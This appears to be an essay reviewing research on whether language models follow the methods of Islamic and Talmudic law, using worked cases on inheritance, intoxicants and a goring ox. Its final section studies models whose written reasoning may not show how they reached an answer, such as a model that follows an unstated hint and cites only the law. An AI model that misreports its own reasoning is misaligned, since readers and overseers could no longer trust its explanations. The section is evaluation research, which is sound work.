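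The guarantee also depends on the rules in the table being right. Abdelwahab illustrates how the program handles the order of actions with a supposed Shafi'i requirement to wash the right arm before the left in ablution. If the user reverses them, the program declares the ablution invalid. The Shafi'i school does require an order for the face, arms, head and feet, but it only recommends starting with the right arm. The program would therefore give a false ruling, and the language model's explanation would repeat the error.

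The user's facts also have to be right. Jurists allow dry ablution for a patient who has water at home but whose doctor has forbidden washing, but that patient can't tell from a button labelled "water absent" what to choose. Abdelwahab argues that chapters on worship are closed because nobody can invent a new prayer, and that jurists fit new circumstances, such as space travel, into existing categories. This describes much of the law of worship reasonably well, but deciding which category fits is often the difficult part, and it happens before the program can look anything up.

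The main proof doesn't cover inheritance because a program has to work out family relationships before it can apply the rules, for instance by following a chain of parents to find an ancestor. Abdelwahab notes that a program can still do this reliably, but not with the simple lookup table, and leaves it for future work.

The paper reports no accuracy figures and no trial on real questions. Abdelwahab connected the system to the language model GLM-4.6 to write summaries, but doesn't report running the model with the grammar restricting its output. A useful trial would give ordinary people written descriptions of cases, let them choose the buttons, and have scholars of the relevant school compare the rulings with that school's books.

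## Following a tradition's method or repeating its vocabulary

Abdelwahab's lookup table always follows its rules because it can only return the ruling for the facts a user enters. A language model isn't restricted in this way. It may write *qiyas* (analogy) and *'illa* (legal cause) in the right places because it has drawn an analogy from a legal cause, or because those words usually appear in such answers. A single correct answer fits both explanations, so an examiner has to change the question and see what happens to the answer.

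### What an examiner could observe

A model that follows a tradition's method should do five things, and Islamic inheritance offers a simple example of each:

- It changes the ruling when the legal cause changes. If a man with a brother also leaves a son, the brother should inherit nothing.
- It keeps the ruling when an irrelevant detail changes. The brother's age or wealth should make no difference.
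- It moves correctly between schools. When the heirs are one daughter and one full brother, the brother gets half under the Sunni schools and nothing under Twelver law.
- It cites texts that support the point in question. Verse 4:11 gives the daughter her half, but the Sunni rule that gives the brother the rest needs a hadith.
- It reaches the answer by valid steps. Each step should follow from the facts, the school's rules and the steps before it.

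An inheritance calculator would pass every check on its rulings, although nobody thinks it understands the law. These checks therefore test whether a system follows a method, not whether it understands it.

The examiner should also score related questions as a group. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of four variants right 80% of the time gets all four right only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). FiqhQA asks for four schools' rulings on the same question, so it could be scored this way.

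The next two items are illustrations of how such a test could work, so they come without scores.

### Illustration: from grape wine to a honey drink

A man drinks a small cup of a fermented honey drink after dinner. A large amount would make him drunk, but this cup doesn't. Has he broken Islamic law?

The Quran forbids *khamr* in verse 5:90, and jurists of every school agree that this covers even a sip of grape wine. *Islam, Alcohol and Identity* (Sheikh and Islam, 2018) explains how they disagreed about other drinks. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools forbid any amount of any drink that can intoxicate. Abu Hanifa forbade drinks such as this one only at the point of intoxication. The table applies both positions to the cup and to some variants.

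| What the man drinks | Abu Hanifa | Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools |
|---|---|---|
| A sip of grape wine | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The small cup of honey drink | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The same cup, brewed in a different town | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Enough of the honey drink to make him drunk | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Honey and water that have not fermented | Permitted | Permitted |

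A model that applied only the rule that Islam forbids intoxicating drinks would get eight of these ten answers right. It would still fail Abu Hanifa's column when those answers are graded as a group, because it would treat the honey drink the same as grape wine.

The two sides start from the same verse but disagree about what *khamr* means. Abu Hanifa takes it to mean fermented grape juice. Others rely on the tradition "Whatever inebriates is khamr", according to a legal passage translated on the website Sacred Texts. If that tradition defines the word, the verse already covers the honey drink. The tenth-century Hanafi jurist al-Tahawi answered with a report from Muhammad's companion Ibn Abbas that *khamr* is forbidden in itself, while every other drink is forbidden only in the amount that intoxicates.

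Abu Hanifa forbade even a sip of grape wine that intoxicates nobody, so intoxication can't be the 'illa, or cause, of that ban in his reasoning. A fluent imitator might still write that the 'illa is intoxication, that the honey drink shares it, and that the Hanafi school therefore forbids the cup by qiyas. Every term is correct and the argument is the textbook one, but it can't be Abu Hanifa's.

A general description of the schools could make the mistake more likely. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) describes Hanafi reasoning as centred on qiyas and the Hanbali school as allowing analogy only within strict limits. Someone who knew only this might expect the Hanafis to extend the ban further than the Hanbalis, but Abu Hanifa extended it less.

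Quran 5:90 is a real verse on the right subject, but citing it doesn't show that a honey drink is forbidden unless the model also gives a reason to count the drink as *khamr*. A checker that looked only for the right verse would not detect that this reason was missing.

The right answer also depends on whether the question is about Abu Hanifa or a Hanafi living now. Khan, in *Did Imam Abu Hanifa Distinguish Between the Legal Rulings for Wine*, confirms that Abu Hanifa distinguished wine from beer, but tells a present-day Hanafi that drinking beer is sinful. Khan allows some other uses of such alcohol, provided nobody consumes even a little of it as an intoxicant, and refers readers to a fatwa on perfumes and deodorants. An examiner should therefore vary the purpose of use when testing a model on the modern ruling, and the amount consumed when testing it on Abu Hanifa's.

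Historians disagree about how the school got from one position to the other. Haidar's *Contesting Intoxication* (2013) argues that Hanafi jurists, perhaps because intoxicants carried a growing stigma, abandoned the narrow ban by reinterpreting the views of Abu Hanifa's pupil al-Shaybani. Sheikh and Islam reply that Haidar generalised without a comprehensive survey of Hanafi texts. The examiner doesn't have to settle this, but the question must give a date or an authority. Otherwise, a model would get full marks for the bad argument that a modern Hanafi shouldn't drink beer because "the Hanafi 'illa is intoxication".

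### Illustration: the ox that gored on someone else's land

The Mishnah, the collection of early rabbinic law on which the Talmud comments, asks what an owner owes when an ox with no record of goring injures another animal on the victim's property. The case appears in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5*. The rules that both sides accept leave one gap:

| Type of damage | In a public place | On the victim's property |
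|---|---|---|
| Eating or trampling | Nothing | Full damages |
| Goring | Half damages | ? |

Rabbi Tarfon fills the gap with an a fortiori argument, which reasons that what holds in a lenient case must hold all the more in a strict one. In public, the law is stricter about goring than about trampling. On the victim's property, trampling already costs full damages, so goring must cost at least as much. If *g* stands for goring and *t* for trampling, the argument is

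*g*(public) = ½ > *t*(public) = 0, so *g*(private) ≥ *t*(private) = 1.

The other sages accept this form of argument but cap what it can prove. It is enough, they say, for the conclusion to be like its source. Goring costs half in public, so the argument can't raise it above half elsewhere:

*g*(private) ≤ *g*(public) = ½.

Rabbi Tarfon first presents his argument as one from goring in public to goring on private land. After the sages reply, he recasts it as one from trampling to goring, apparently so that the source will be a case with full damages. The sages give the same answer, because the argument still depends on the half damages for public goring to show that goring is the stricter category. The law follows the sages.

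The Talmud traces the cap to the story of Miriam, the sister of Moses. God says that if her father had spat in her face, she would have been in disgrace for seven days. By that reasoning, God's rebuke should bring a longer punishment, which the Talmud puts at fourteen days, but in the verse God sentences her to seven. As My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 25* explains, the argument shows that her punishment can't be shorter than seven days, but not that it should be longer.

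According to the discussion in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 25*, Rabbi Tarfon rejects the cap only where it would leave the a fortiori argument with no effect. He accepts it in Miriam's case because the argument still establishes seven days after the cap removes the other seven. For the ox, the Torah already sets half damages, so capping the result at half would make the argument pointless. The sages apply the cap even then.

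An imitator could go wrong in two opposite ways. The argument's standard wording leads so naturally to "full damages" that a model may stop there. Or it may remember the famous answer, half, without being able to use the rule that produces it. These variants would help to tell the difference:

- The ox bites or kicks the other animal. The owner still owes half, because the Mishnah groups biting and kicking with goring. A model guided by the words alone could treat a bite as eating or a kick as trampling and award full damages.
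- The ox has an established record of goring. Its owner pays in full even in public, so the cap no longer lowers the result.
- The question asks for Rabbi Tarfon's view of Miriam's punishment. The answer is seven days, but a model that has learned only that "Rabbi Tarfon rejects the cap" would say fourteen.

All of this material has been online for years, so an examiner should also invent a case whose answer no model could have memorised. Suppose that under a made-up code, a person who causes smoke damage owes nothing in a market and the full loss in a workshop. A person who causes water damage owes at least a third of the loss anywhere, and exactly a third in a market. The examiner then asks what a person owes for water damage in a workshop. The sages' method gives a third, and Rabbi Tarfon's gives the full loss.

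The same page of Talmud restricts another kind of inference, which applies a rule from one passage to another because they share a phrase. The phrase should be superfluous in its own passage. If it isn't, an opponent can refute the comparison by pointing out a relevant difference between the two cases. Language models find shared phrases easily, but the inference also depends on these further checks.

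### Ranks of jurists and forms of reasoning

Omran and colleagues approach the question by asking which kind of jurist a model resembles. They ran no models themselves. They compared classical accounts of what jurists must be able to do with published tests and descriptions of systems such as GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro, ALLaM and Fanar. Their conclusions cover four ranks:

| Rank | The jurist's work | Their verdict on models |
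|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Analyses legal principles and categories | Partly simulate it |
| Mufti | Answers a person's question in the light of the circumstances | Inadequate |
| Jurist who works within a school | Reconciles or ranks the school's competing opinions | Unsatisfactory |
| Follower (*muqallid*) | Adheres to established positions without independent reasoning | Far better at recall, but still dependent |

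They also think models are most consistent at deduction from clear texts and are good at sorting cases into established categories. Models are less reliable, in their view, at analogy from a legal cause, reasoning about causes, and inference to the best explanation.

Each rank needs a different amount of method. A follower only has to know the school's position and apply it to the facts. Deciding which of two Hanafi opinions is stronger takes much more method. A high score on inheritance questions, where the examiner has already chosen the rules, is evidence of the follower's skill but little evidence of the skills the other ranks need.

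The verdict on muftis rests on what Omran and colleagues call passive context, meaning the questioner's intention, local custom and the likely consequences of a ruling. They quote the medieval jurist al-Qarafi, who told muftis to ask about the custom of a questioner's region and not to apply old books uncritically. A model can use such information if the user supplies it, but the user may not know that it matters. An examiner could test how a model handles local custom by having two users ask the same question from towns with different customs. A third user could leave the town out, to see whether the model's reply includes a question about location.

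The study is a literature review, so its conclusions depend on the evidence it cites, and some go beyond that evidence. For example, it reports that leading models exceed 85% on formally bounded legal tasks and decline sharply on open-ended ones, and it names a test called PLawBench. But the footnote cites LegalBench, a different test from 2023, so the figure needs better support.

It also reports that models are weak at identifying the 'illa, citing the test by Elmahjub and colleagues, but this was one of the tasks GPT-5 did better on in that test. The test better supports doubts about models' ability to reason by analogy, though that evidence comes from very few questions.

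Omran and colleagues also state that models show no systematic awareness of how reliable a chain of transmission is. The best scores in Abdelaal and colleagues' test suggest that a model can at least learn many of the grades scholars have given reports. But that test left out the chains, so it doesn't show whether a model could grade a report on its own or would give a weak report less weight in a ruling.

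*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, presented at ICML in 2026, classifies possible errors into six failure modes. According to its abstract, each mode pairs a concept from Islamic jurisprudence with a known type of machine-learning failure. The paper draws on chains of transmission, codified schools, grades of certainty and the authority of scholars, and proposes a research agenda. The abstract reports no test on models, so the taxonomy can't show how common each failure is or whether the six are distinct in practice. A first test could have several specialists independently sort the same wrong answers into the six categories and measure how often they agree.

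### The case for imitation

The argument that models only imitate legal reasoning has three premises:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, and legal writing is full of recurring forms.
2. A model that had learned only those forms would do well on familiar cases and badly where the answer depends on an exception, an exact condition or a source.
3. Models fail in this way.

Language models are trained to predict text, and Omran and colleagues rely heavily on this fact when they call the models' output a statistical reproduction of patterns that look like reasoning. But the fact doesn't tell us what a model learns from that training. A system that can divide an estate can predict the last line of a worked inheritance case much more easily, so training on prediction could teach a model the method as well as the style.

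A good deal of evidence supports the third premise. Some models quoted the Quran's general rule for a mother's share of an inheritance but missed the exception in the next clause. Others explained rulings better than they listed conditions, or built clever Talmudic arguments on invented passages. Most of these results come from small or older models, and the Talmudic ones are anecdotes.

The second premise is the weakest, because ignorance would produce many of the same failures. A well-trained jurist who had never read a particular manual couldn't list its conditions either, but could still discuss their purpose. To separate ignorance from a lack of method, an examiner has to supply the relevant texts and then change the case. Without that control, the failures show that models write about the law more fluently than their knowledge justifies, which is a danger to users but doesn't establish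 that the models lack a method.

Human students also learn by imitation. Omran and colleagues describe how Muslim students memorise short primers and then study commentaries that restore the detail the primers leave out. A follower of a school may never go beyond its established positions. If learning from examples ruled out following a method, few jurists would count as following one.

This is a good reply to the argument from training, but it doesn't show that models have learned what students learn. A teacher checks whether a student has learned more than the primer by changing the case, and models should be tested the same way. There is some reason to expect their answers to be less stable than a student's. In Broyde's trial, for instance, GPT-4's conclusion changed between the short answers and the long essay, which in a student would show that they had not mastered the material.

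### The case for partial method-following

The opposing argument is strongest for inheritance:

1. A system that solves many unfamiliar cases in which several rules interact is probably applying those rules, or something equivalent to them.
2. Most of the MAWARITH inheritance cases were unfamiliar to the models.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the first three steps correctly in 74% of them.

The second premise is plausible. The cases include 36 types of relative. There are 376,992 ways to choose five of them, or about 371,000 without the sets that contain both a husband and a wife. The total would be higher if it also counted different numbers of relatives of each type. The team also tested the models before it released the collection.

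However, there are far fewer different problems than families. A son excludes every brother, uncle and cousin, so thousands of family lists lead to the same division. A model could do well by recognising a modest number of common patterns. That would weaken the first premise, though a model that reliably recognised which relatives to ignore would already have learned part of the method.

Most of Gemini's errors were in identifying the heirs. When it identified them correctly, it rarely gave them the wrong shares. It may be following the procedure but missing some of the rules on which relatives block others from inheriting, or it may be matching families to standard sets of heirs and their usual fractions. To help distinguish these explanations, an examiner could take a case with a large family that Gemini solved correctly, remove only the son, and check whether Gemini reconsiders every relative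 he had blocked.

Further support comes from questions that combine several facts, which Abdelaal and colleagues report separated strong and weak models more than any other type of fiqh question, with scores of 87.2% and 41.1%. One example is working out whether someone has omitted an essential part of an act or violated a condition for it, and what follows. The gap could reflect better recall as well as better reasoning, because the questions are multiple-choice and come from a well-known book.

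The evidence that models follow a tradition's method is weaker outside fixed procedures. GPT-4 reasoned well in parts of Broyde's trial, but only from texts that he had chosen. For fiqh, nobody has shown with a large set of new cases that a model can establish an 'illa and then apply it consistently. So the best models probably follow part of a tradition's method when the rules are explicit, but it is unclear whether they do so for the analogies that take most of jurists' effort.

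### Whether a written explanation shows how the model decided

A reader can check a model's written steps against the school's rules, but this doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. The model has learned to produce text of this kind, and may have written it to justify an answer it reached another way.

The evidence from 2025 is mixed. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, specialists found that three weaker models often gave invalid reasons for correct choices. When a stated reason wouldn't lead to the answer, something else probably produced it. But a false reason sometimes leads to the right answer by luck, and in those cases the model may have used it. The study didn't separate these possibilities, so its figures measure how often explanations were bad, not how often they misreported what produced the answer.

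However, GPT-4o did better on AlDahoul and Zaki's inheritance questions when it worked through the steps. This suggests that writing out the steps helped it answer, although the prompt also listed the procedure, which may also have helped. Omran and colleagues add that a model's reasons can change after a small change to the prompt. The research they cite for this is from 2024, so it predates most current reasoning models and may not describe them well.

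An experimenter could test whether a model's conclusion depends on its written steps by editing them. Suppose a model writes that goring costs half damages in public, applies the sages' cap, and concludes that it costs half on the victim's property. The experimenter changes "half" to "a third" in the first step and lets the model continue. If it still concludes "half" without objecting to the change, it probably remembered the Mishnah's answer rather than deriving it from the steps. The invented case about water damage would be a cleaner test because it has no famous answer to remember.

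Another test would ask a multiple-choice question with and without a note that a respected scholar chose option C. If the model switches to C when the note is added but cites only the law in its explanation, it has left out the reason for the switch.

A model's explanation can be useful to a scholar even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, as long as the texts it cites are real and each step of the argument is valid. But one sound argument doesn't show that the model will apply the same rule when the next questioner's facts are slightly different.
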